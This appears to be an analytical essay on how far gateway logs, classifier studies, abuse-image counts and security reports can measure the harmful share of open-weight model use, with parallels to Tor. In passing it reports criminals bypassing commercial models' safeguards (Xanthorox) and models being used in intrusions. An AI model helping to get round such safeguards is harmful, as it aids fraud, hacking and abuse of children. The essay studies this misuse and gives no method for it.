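Gateways normally keep metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its content. Vercel, a cloud company that runs a gateway, says in its guide *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* that it logs the number of tokens, response time and cost of every request, and that customers can group these by user. Such a log can show that one account sent ten thousand requests overnight, but not whether the requests were for product descriptions or phishing letters.

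OpenRouter, another gateway, does not store prompts or answers by default. It makes exceptions for customers who turn on logging, for customers who let it use their text in return for a 1 per cent discount, and for suspected CSAM. Some models also carry a warning that OpenRouter or the host may keep any request to prevent abuse. Providers of closed models often keep more. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, which can include prompts, answers and its classifiers' results.

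Even a company that sees the text may not check it for harm. Vercel's gateway has no built-in moderation, and Vercel warns customers in its guide that they lose a closed provider's filtering when they switch to an open-weight model. The app's developer then has to run a separate classifier, so any counts of flagged requests are scattered among the developers who run one.

CSAM is an exception, because OpenRouter screens requests for it in transit, even for customers who have opted out of all data retention. OpenRouter could use this screening to calculate the share of requests it flags as CSAM. But it handled 209 billion requests in the year to November 2026, so a screen that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million would have produced about 209,000 false alarms.

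### Topics in 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the thirteen months to November 2025. The researchers came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. They never saw a prompt. They had metadata for billions of requests and topic labels for a random sample of about 0.25 per cent, which OpenRouter's software produced as follows:

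1. The software takes up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.
2. A Google text classifier assigns one or more topics from a fixed list, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The software drops any topic with a score below 0.5.

The researchers then grouped the topics into broader categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. In most of their analyses, they left out prompts that fitted no category.

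Open-weight models handled roughly 30 per cent of all tokens by late 2025. About 52 per cent of those tokens were roleplay and 15 to 20 per cent were programming. For Chinese open-weight models alone, roleplay was about 33 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay because these models often have fewer content filters. Token counts probably exaggerate the number of people who use the models for roleplay, since a roleplay app typically resends the story so far with each new message.

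The researchers placed the "Adult" topic from Google's list under roleplay, where it made up 15.4 per cent of tokens across all models, open and closed. If the same proportion held for open-weight models, adult content would be about 8 per cent of their tokens, and the share could well be higher if people use these models to avoid filters. The label doesn't separate legal erotica from the kind of roleplay about children that UpGuard found on exposed servers.

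The label also depends on how a prompt begins, because the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters. In English, that is about 250 tokens, or about 4 per cent of the average prompt on OpenRouter, which had grown to more than 6,000 tokens. A story that opens in a tavern and turns sexual or criminal several pages later would count as a game.

These categories cannot be used to estimate the share of use that is harmful. A request for malware counts as programming, as does a request for help fixing a website, and a request for a scam letter in Spanish counts as translation. Most roleplay harms nobody. The 52 per cent figure shows only that much of the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025 was entertainment, which is some evidence that their users are not mainly researchers or mainly criminals.

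It is also unclear whose prompts the sample included. Aubakirova and colleagues say they sampled only customers who had agreed to it in return for a discount. According to its current data policy, OpenRouter also categorises some prompts from customers who have not agreed, and stores the results without linking them to an account. This matters for measuring harm because someone planning a fraud would probably not give up their privacy for a 1 per cent discount.

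The researchers acknowledge that they studied one platform and that their data leave out local use, companies' internal systems and much other business use, but elsewhere in the paper they call OpenRouter's traffic "representative". OpenRouter earns a fee of about 5 per cent on what customers spend, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, and a16z has invested in OpenRouter. Both therefore gain financially if readers conclude that people use many different models and need a service to switch between them. This is no reason to doubt the token counts, but neither organisation had much incentive to look for harm.

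### A denominator that can double in a month

The 30 per cent figure was soon out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens a week over the same period, so open-weight traffic grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion tokens a week.

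The 52 per cent figure for roleplay is therefore probably much too high for late 2026. Even if people's roleplay with open-weight models had grown tenfold in that year, it would now make up only about 4.5 per cent of open-weight tokens. Harmful use would likewise shrink as a share of tokens if it grew more slowly than other use.

Vercel's gateway, which mainly serves companies' apps, recorded an even faster change:

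| Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the figures to July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives those for August. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached 62 per cent on 22 August, a single-day record. By October, it was above 70 per cent in Vercel's index, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

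Total tokens on Vercel's gateway also grew by 59 per cent in July, so open-weight tokens roughly doubled that month. If the amount of harmful use had stayed the same, its share of open-weight tokens would have roughly halved. Researchers who calculate a harmful share from these logs therefore need to give its date as well as its unit, and to measure harmful and total use over the same period.

In its July figures, Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. That left out Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share was somewhat higher.

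Ranking models by tokens gives very different results from ranking them by spending. In July, Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, received 65 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 per cent of the tokens. If 1 per cent of open-weight use and 0.2 per cent of closed use were harmful, the harmful share of all use on the gateway in August would be 0.65 per cent by tokens but 0.31 per cent by spending, because open-weight tokens are much cheaper.

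The growth of agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task, has a similar effect. OpenRouter classifies customers' access keys by how they are used. Keys with agent-like use accounted for 19 per cent of its tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026, when they made only 21 per cent of requests. If 1 per cent of all other use were harmful and no agent use were, the harmful share of tokens would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.21 per cent over that period, although nobody's behaviour had improved. The harmful share of requests would have been 0.79 per cent in November 2026. Agents can also do harm, and one agent attacking a company's network could use more tokens than thousands of people writing abusive messages.

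### Chats with harm labels

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring what share of the use of hosted open-weight models is harmful. Its dataset contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models, most of them open-weight, on a free research website. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 5 per cent of the conversations, more than half of them for sexual content.

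Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers ran two classifiers on a million conversations. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 6 per cent of users' messages, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier of abusive language, flagged about 8 per cent. More than 10 per cent of messages were flagged by at least one classifier, but fewer than 4 per cent by both. The share of messages flagged can therefore vary by a factor of nearly three depending on which classifier researchers use and how they combine the two, before any correction for the classifiers' errors.

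These classifiers detect offensive text rather than harmful use. A violent scene in a novel can trigger them, while a polite email that asks a pensioner to confirm a bank password won't. The users of both websites were also unusual, because many came to try out or compare chatbots when these were new, and some tested what the models would refuse. The 5 per cent is a fair estimate for that website in 2023, but a poor guide to open-weight models now that most tokens come from agents.

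Closed providers have since found ways to study their logs without publishing them or having staff read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group that omits personal details. It discards groups that contain too few people, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions.

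Clio has helped Anthropic find harm that is hard to recognise in a single chat, such as a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. It also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged requests for advice on the user's own CV, ordinary programming questions and combat in Dungeons & Dragons. But Clio discards small groups of chats to protect privacy, and this hides rare uses, including some of the most harmful. The published results on general use describe what people do with Claude but don't give the overall share of use that is harmful.

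OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose, and excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but it would remove many of the users that a study of harm needs to include. If 1 per cent of users did harm and OpenAI had banned half of them, the harmful share of the remaining accounts would be about 0.5 per cent.

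Researchers can't simply apply rates from closed assistants to open-weight models. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that games and roleplay made up 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages, while roleplay made up about 52 per cent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in the same year. The first figure is a share of messages and the second a share of tokens, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. People evidently choose different models for different purposes, and this may include harmful ones.

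### What hosted logs leave open

Even if hosts labelled harm well and published the results, their logs would cover only hosted use. Suppose 60 per cent of all use is hosted and 0.5 per cent of that is harmful. Hosted use then contributes 0.3 percentage points to the overall harmful share. The other 40 per cent of use is local. If between 0.5 and 10 per cent of local use is harmful, it adds between 0.2 and 4 points, so the overall share is anywhere from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent.

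The result depends on how much use is hosted as well as on how harmful local use is:

| Hosted share of use | 0.5% of local use harmful | 2% of local use harmful | 10% of local use harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The 10 per cent is an assumption, and nothing in the hosted logs supports it over 5 or 20 per cent. Local use could be more benign than hosted use, for example if much of it is by hospitals and law firms that want to keep records on their own machines. If no local use were harmful, the overall harmful share in the 60 per cent case would be 0.3 per cent.

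Nobody knows the hosted share either. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He says large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal of open-weight use, but he has not seen them report it separately. The hosting company Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research. That is more than 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's total weekly volume in late November. Adding the two figures would double-count any requests that OpenRouter forwarded to Fireworks.

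Estimates of local use are weaker still. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, but noted that these are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, makes the same criticism and proposes the company's own tool, which can report usage even when a model runs on a laptop. The tool would cover only people who chose to install it, and few criminals are likely to do so.

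### Whether harmful users avoid logs

The range from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent can also be expressed in terms of where harmful use takes place. In that example, harmful hosted use is 0.3 per cent of all use. If *a* is the fraction of all harmful use that is local, the overall harmful share is 0.3 / (1 − *a*) per cent:

| Fraction of harmful use that is local (*a*) | Overall harmful share |
|---|---|
| 40% (the same as for all use) | 0.5% |
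| 70% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 93% | 4.3% |

The top of the range is therefore correct only if 93 per cent of harmful use takes place locally. That share is more plausible if harmful users strongly avoid services that might record them, and the evidence suggests that this avoidance varies with the type of harm.

CSAM is the clearest case of avoidance. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Anyone who runs such a model at home avoids a host's filters and doesn't appear in its records. A figure close to the bottom row wouldn't be surprising for this category, and a low rate of flagged requests at hosts would then be very weak evidence that people make little of the material.

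For fraud and other written material, the incentives are weaker. Hosted models are convenient and very cheap. At the price that Vercel's guide lists for DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.18 per million output tokens, a fraudster could generate ten thousand letters of 500 tokens each for about 90 cents. The guide estimates that running one's own servers becomes cheaper than using a hosted open-weight model only above 50 million tokens a day, so most offenders would save no money by doing so. The strongest open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary home computer. AI companies' reports of malicious accounts confirm that some offenders use services that can monitor them.

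In late 2025, open-weight models handled about 58 per cent of roleplay tokens on OpenRouter but only about 30 per cent of all tokens. This is weak evidence that roleplay users choose open-weight models to avoid filters and refusals. But these users were still sending their stories through OpenRouter, which keeps metadata and can read the text, so they did not necessarily mind being logged.

*WildChat* also suggests that many people will use a service even if somebody might see what they type. Its users had agreed to publication, yet classifiers flagged more than a tenth of their messages. More than 12 million search sessions on Ahmia sought CSAM, although that search engine filters it out. However, the *WildChat* users were anonymous and mostly risked embarrassment, while someone who asks a paid host for help with a crime may have given it a credit card number.

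Instead of running a model at home, users who worry about records can pick a host that promises not to keep prompts, or a gateway that does not store them by default. Such use is hosted but leaves no text to analyse, so the share of use that researchers could label from stored logs is smaller than the hosted share. If hosts kept the text of only half of the hosted use in the example, the visible part would fall from 60 to 30 per cent of all use. If the harmful share were still 0.5 per cent in the visible part and up to 10 per cent in the rest, the upper limit on the overall harmful share would rise from 4.3 to 7.2 per cent.

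A single company's logs can't show how many people have left for a host that keeps no logs. When an account stops sending harmful requests, its owner may have given up, opened another account, moved to such a host or downloaded a model. The company can't tell these cases apart, though only giving up reduces harm.

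## Records of harm and benefit, and what a share can settle

Logs and scans miss most local use of open-weight models, but harmful local use sometimes leaves evidence, such as an abuse image or a piece of malware, that charities, police and security companies find and count. Their records show that some people do serious harm with open-weight models, but nobody can calculate the harmful share of use from them without knowing total use. Even an exact share would not settle whether publishing the models was wise, because that also depends on how much damage the harmful uses do, how much good the others do, and what would have happened without the models.

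### Counts of AI-made abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed another 6,310 images, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to the bdnews24.com article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026).

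The increase looks less steady once 2024 is included. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024:

| Period | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | No comparable figure |

The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before it rose again. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It recorded 491 reports containing AI-made CSAM in 2025, two and a half times as many as in 2024, but the number of images and videos rose by only about 15 per cent.

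The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make CSAM with AI. Its best evidence comes from dark-web forums, where analysts have seen members warn each other that cloud services might keep records. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services for CSAM. One forum offered 202 models in December 2025, including some trained on images of known victims. This evidence supports the suspicion that people who make CSAM avoid services that could log their activity. But forum members are probably more careful than most offenders, and the IWF has also found AI-made CSAM on hosted chatbot sites that advertise on mainstream social media.

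The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States has the largest collection of reports. US companies must report any CSAM they become aware of to its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of the reports did not concern AI-made abuse images, so the increase does not mean that such images rose twentyfold.

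In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked. For six months journalists and a Senate press release presented that total as a surge in AI-made CSAM, until Bloomberg found out what Amazon had been reporting. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 of the reports, and by its own account none involved AI-generated material. The form had only one box for generative AI, and Amazon ticked it when it scanned the training data for its own models and found apparent matches to known abuse images of real children. Many of these matches were false because Amazon had set its scanner to report anything doubtful.

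NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole of 2025, in which each figure is a minimum:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Training data, from Amazon | 1,100,000 |
| Training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Trying to make it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
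| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
| AI's role unknown | 133,000 |

In its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC says more than 182,000 reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. These were 12 per cent of the reports linked to AI and 0.9 per cent of all 21.3 million reports. A later version of NCMEC's web page *Generative AI* gives the AI-linked total for 2025 as more than 400,000, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports.

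The number of files labelled as AI-made also depends on who does the labelling. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files this way, while the reporting companies labelled just over 11,000. Those companies supply over 99 per cent of CyberTipline reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total in 2025. If someone runs an image model at home and keeps the results there, these companies have nothing to report. NCMEC's figures therefore mostly describe online services, while the IWF's forum evidence comes from people who avoid those services.

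Counts of abuse sites on Tor have a similar weakness. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* reports that the centre's crawler found 5,240 onion services hosting CSAM in eight days of March 2024 and 20,918 in eight days of early April. The number of images and videos on them rose by only 9 per cent, probably because the crawler had found many more addresses for the same sites.

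### The model behind an incident

Investigators who find a harmful file often can't tell which model made it. The IWF can sometimes find the model's name in an image's metadata, but people can remove it, and the IWF's totals don't separate open models from closed ones. Its analysts have the impression that new open video models may have contributed to the rise in videos in 2025, but the IWF doesn't record whether they did.

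Police cases tend to start with a victim and often identify the app used, but the company behind the app may run an open-weight model without telling anyone. In a 2023 Spanish case, 20 girls came forward as victims of apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures, and 11 boys were involved in making or sharing the images. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM since 2023, but gives no breakdown by model.

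Malware is easier to trace to an AI model if it contacts a hosted model while it runs. Google found that PROMPTSTEAL, a program used by a Russian state-backed hacking group, sent its requests to Hugging Face, so investigators could see where the model was. If the hackers had written the program in advance with a model on their own machine, the finished code might have shown no trace of the model.

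Criminals' descriptions of their tools are unreliable. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a malicious service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. In *Malla* (2024), an early study of such services, Lin, Cui and colleagues examined 212 of them and identified eight underlying models, some open and uncensored and others commercial.

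Security firms give different accounts of how often criminals now run models themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes the practice as growing but limited. In the underground discussions the firm followed, local models still performed worse than commercial ones, which remained more productive even for people with openly malicious aims. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, describes individual criminals increasingly running open-source tools locally. The accounts may differ because they cover different periods and open models improved quickly that year, or because the firms watched different criminals.

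Flashpoint also collected over 22 million illicit posts about AI in those six months. But it notes that criminals who run tools locally need underground networks less, so the number of posts could fall as local use grows. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* says that skilled attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums than beginners do.

A firm's reports also depend on what it can observe. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's own Gemini models, break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigated, and the group's research. Google can observe abuse of Gemini directly, but it learns about abuse of a locally run model only if a victim calls Mandiant or a researcher comes across it. Incident databases such as the OECD's rely mainly on news coverage, so they are likely to omit cases that journalists haven't reported.

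### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Records can miss nearly all of the people involved. Playpen, a child abuse site on Tor, had more than 150,000 users, and the FBI's operation against it led to 898 arrests (Levine and Lynn, 2020, *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists*). That is about six arrests for every thousand users, though some people may have had several accounts.

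Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a hotline knows of 200 frauds committed with open models, the police know of 150, and 30 cases are on both lists. The hotline has found 30 of the police's 150 cases, or 20 per cent. If it has also found 20 per cent of all cases, its 200 imply a total of 1,000. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the lengths of the lists and *m* as the number of cases on both, the estimate is:

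*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The lists together contain 320 different cases, so the other 680 are on neither.

This works only if a case on one list is no more and no less likely than any other case to be on the second. Suppose that the true total is 1,000 in each of these situations:

| Relationship between the lists | Cases on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 1,000 |
| The hotline passes many of its cases to the police | 100 | 300 |
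| The hotline watches forums, while the police hear mostly from companies | 5 | 6,000 |

NCMEC and the IWF work together, which would increase the overlap between their records, but they also look in different places, which would reduce it. The overlap alone can't show which effect is stronger. Missed matches would also raise the estimate. If analysts recognised only 15 of the 30 shared cases, it would double to 2,000.

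With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them. But somebody who makes abuse images offline and never shares them can't appear on any list. Even a correct total would be only the numerator of a harmful share.

### Evidence of benefit

Benefits leave fewer records than harms because no hotline collects reports of them, but published research is an exception. For the CSET review, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open models and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. Of the 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required access to its weights, such as compressing it or examining its internal workings. These were 242 distinct papers, because some appeared under more than one family. For comparison, the researchers also looked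 at 137 papers that used closed models, and almost all of them only sent the models prompts.

This is good evidence that open weights allow research that closed models don't. It is little help in estimating the amount of benefit, because Miller and colleagues chose their sample to find different kinds of use and studied only published research. The 258 papers are 46 per cent of those they reviewed, but many of the rest mentioned a model without using it, so the percentage isn't a share of research either.

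Economic estimates are even less direct. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* acknowledges that few studies cover the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and instead cites related figures that don't measure AI models. A European Commission study estimated that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study found that open-source software may contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP in the long run.

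Prices can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how much money open-weight models save customers. On Vercel's gateway in August 2026, these models accounted for 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of spending. For every $100 customers spent on the gateway, $14 therefore went to open-weight models, and the same tokens would have cost $109 at the average price of the closed models there. The real saving is probably much smaller, since without open-weight models many customers would have bought fewer tokens or chosen a cheap closed model.

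Surveys of adoption disagree widely. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically compiled table of published figures, lists results from 11 to 79 per cent, including these:

| Publisher and period | Basis | Result for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | About 500 decision-makers at large US companies | 11% of use |
| Databricks, February 2023 to March 2024 | Data from over 10,000 customers | 76% of companies with language models used at least one |
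| McKinsey, Mozilla Foundation and McGovern Foundation, 2025 | Over 700 technology leaders and developers | 63% said their organisation used one |
| Mozilla and SlashData, May 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to software | 79% used one |

Most of the gap comes from the definitions. Menlo divided all use between open and closed models, while the other three counted anyone who used an open model, even if they also used closed ones. In the 2026 survey, 71 per cent of developers used closed models and half used both kinds. The publishers also have a stake in the result. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, while Databricks sells tools for running open ones and Mozilla campaigns for open technology.

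Adoption doesn't measure benefit. Among developers who had adopted open models, 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Developers who hadn't may have learned something useful or wasted their time.

### One harmful use against 999 good ones

Even with full records of harm and benefit, the share of uses that are harmful would not show whether the harm or the benefit was greater. Suppose people use a model 1,000 times. Each of 999 uses produces one unit of benefit, and the remaining use causes 10,000 units of harm. Only 0.1 per cent of uses are harmful, but total harm exceeds total benefit by 9,001 units.

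Let *h* be the harmful share, *b* the average benefit of a beneficial use and *d* the average damage of a harmful one. If every use is one or the other, the average balance per use is (1 − *h*)*b* − *hd*. Benefit and damage are equal when:

*h* = *b* / (*b* + *d*)

With *b* set to 1, the break-even share falls quickly as the damage grows:

| Damage per harmful use | Break-even harmful share |
|---|---|
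| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

If 5 per cent of uses are harmful, the model does more good than harm when a typical harmful use does 10 times as much harm as a typical beneficial use does good, but not when it does 100 times as much. Two people who agree on the share can therefore disagree about the balance because one is thinking of spam and the other of child abuse.

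The average damage may also be harder to measure than the share of harmful uses, because a few extreme cases can account for most of the damage. If one use in 10,000 is extremely damaging, a random sample of 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of including no such case. For a similar reason, the Centre for Future Generations warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

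Benefit and harm may have no common unit. Many people would refuse to say how many hours of programming time saved would make up for one sexual image of a real child, and their refusal would not be an error in calculation.

### What would have happened without the model

Some of the harm people do with open models would happen without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. They ask analysts to specify a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, and consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. They judged earlier studies of misuse by this standard and found the research insufficient to establish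 the marginal risk.

Benefits need the same treatment, since a programmer without an open model might have used a closed one. In the example of 1,000 uses, the result depends on how much of each would have happened anyway:

| Would have happened anyway | Benefit added | Damage added | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 999 | 10,000 | −9,001 |
| 10% of the benefit, 95% of the damage | 899 | 500 | +399 |
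| 95% of both | 50 | 500 | −450 |

The harmful share is 0.1 per cent in every row.

Open models probably add a great deal to the production of AI-made CSAM, because the offenders whom the IWF observes reject cloud services and would have few other ways to make such images. Their contribution to hacking is less clear. An article in Lawfare describes an intrusion that used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. Removing every open model would not have stopped that attack. But if Anthropic and OpenAI had closed the attacker's accounts, the attacker could have switched to an open model, so open models may make other companies' safeguards less effective even when attackers start with closed ones.

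One objection to marginal risk is that it depends on what is already available. If five open models are equally capable, withdrawing one changes very little, so each has a marginal risk near zero even if the five together do serious harm. A developer who compares each new model with the last few releases could find little marginal risk every time while the total risk kept rising. To judge open release as a policy, analysts would have to compare the present with a world that had none of these models, which is much harder to describe.

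People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. If critics must demonstrate added harm before a release is restricted, the difficulty of observing local use favours release. The Centre for Future Generations would put the burden on developers and have them publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. Under that rule, the same lack of data counts against release. More measurement would narrow the disagreement, but until then the choice is about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

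### From a share to a verdict on Tor

Critics of Tor have drawn policy conclusions from the share of harmful sites since at least 2013, when Guitton called for an end to the development of onion services. That percentage alone isn't enough to support his conclusion, because it doesn't show how valuable the harmless sites were or where offenders would have gone instead.

Levine and Lynn reach the same conclusion with a better argument. They cite the finding that 83 per cent of onion-service "traffic" involved abuse sites, although the study counted descriptor requests rather than traffic. But their argument would hold even if the figure were much lower, because it rests mainly on what people could still do without onion services. They want the Tor Project to stop work only on onion services and to keep Tor Browser, which lets people visit ordinary websites anonymously. With the browser, a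 dissident could still run a site on a server in a freer country, and a whistle-blower could still contact a newspaper through its ordinary website. If they are right, ending onion services would deprive abusers of their meeting places and reduce privacy only slightly.

That probably underestimates the loss to some dissidents, since a government can threaten or block an ordinary site's visible host. Levine and Lynn reply that onion services don't reliably protect against governments either, because a well-funded opponent can locate them. But the same weakness helps the police find abusers, as the Playpen case shows.

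They also ask what dissidents would do without onion services, but not what abusers would do. Since 2017 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has found 2.9 million abuse images and videos on onion services, and ten times as many confirmed or suspected ones on the ordinary web that people could reach through onion services. Most of the material is therefore already stored outside Tor, and the onion forums mainly link to it. The centre believes that distribution on this scale would be impossible without those forums. That is plausible, since the forums bring together people who would struggle to find each other elsewhere, but nobody has tested how many would regroup on another network or in encrypted chats.

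The centre asks for less than Levine and Lynn do, wanting only that the Tor Project act on abuse. It has identified 44,336 onion services that hosted CSAM, and thinks that an organisation able to reduce such harm has a duty to do so, whatever the share of harmless sites. A commenter on Mathewson's post about the 2014 study objected that a blocklist would push abuse sites to hide their contents behind logins, making it harder for the police to watch them. Knowing what share of the whole network is harmful can't resolve this dispute about the effects of a blocklist, though a trial of one might.

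Mathewson defends onion services by pointing out that criminals also use cars for getaways and window shades for concealment. On this view, any privacy tool strong and convenient enough for people to want will also be abused. That is a good answer to anyone who would condemn the network over a single abuse site, but it applies equally whether the harmful share is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. People accept that criminals use cars because the benefits of cars are large and obvious. Mathewson conceded that in 2014 onion services were not yet very usable for the average person, and wanted developers to change that. If they succeeded, the benefits would grow and the harmful share would fall, but the amount of abuse might stay the same.

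The gains and losses also fall on different people, as Jardine and colleagues argue about Tor in repressive and free countries. Similarly, the researchers and companies that benefit from open-weight models are mostly not the people who appear in abuse images. Of the AI-made abuse images for which the IWF recorded the victim's sex in 2025, 97 per cent showed girls. Even if the total benefit clearly exceeded the total harm, those girls would have received little of it, and somebody would still have to justify the harm done to them.

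## The ethics of measuring people who expect not to be watched

Much of the evidence on harmful use comes from observing people who believed nobody could see them. After controversies in 2008 and 2014, Tor researchers began to limit what they collect, and they can now ask a board of colleagues to check their plans. Critics say these researchers protected Tor's users but overlooked the children some of those users harm. Studies of open-weight models raise both problems, and researchers have not yet agreed how to handle them.

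### Recording traffic at an exit relay

In *Shining Light in Dark Places* (2008), McCoy, Bauer and colleagues presented the first study of how people used a working anonymity network. They ran Tor relays, logged users' internet addresses and recorded the first 150 bytes of each session, which can include the start of a request for a web page. The next day, Soghoian reported in *Researchers could face legal risks for Tor network snooping* (2008) that the team had sought neither legal advice nor approval from their university's human-subjects committee. He warned that they could face up to five years in prison under the US Wiretap Act.

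CEI's *Researchers May Face Wiretapping Charges* defended the researchers by arguing that Tor users had sent them the data voluntarily, as if by fax. But Tor users rely on a relay only to pass their traffic on to a website, whereas a fax is sent to the person meant to read it. Dingledine later made the same distinction in legal terms, writing that looking at the content of traffic is wiretapping unless you are at one end of the connection.

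A relay operator who knew some of the researchers made a better argument in a comment on Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ethics, Information Security Research, and Institutional Review Boards* (2008). He wrote that they had studied network traffic, not people, and that Tor users know they must assume relay operators log everything they can. The University of Colorado agreed that the work was not human-subjects research, and found that it involved no personally identifying information and broke no rules. That cleared the researchers but also showed how little the rules covered. Tor users who know that an operator might log their traffic have not necessarily given permission for it.

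In 2011 Soghoian proposed that the academic community enforce its own standards by having the committees that select conference papers ask for proof of ethical and legal clearance and reject any study that crossed certain bright lines (Hall, 2011). According to the Tor Project's notes from a panel that year, he added that researchers should eavesdrop on a network only to study that network. He was criticizing, among other work, a 2010 paper on web searches that had used Tor's exit traffic as a convenient source of data. A study of harmful use on Tor would satisfy this rule.

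McCoy told the panel that his team had thought the Tor study was acceptable because reviewers had raised no ethical objections to an earlier study in which he attacked another anonymity network. Dingledine, by contrast, said that research groups that asked him how to collect data safely were referred to a lawyer and then gave up, which left the field to less careful people. Stricter rules could therefore make the published research worse, unless they came with guidance for careful researchers on how to proceed.

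### Research data in a criminal case

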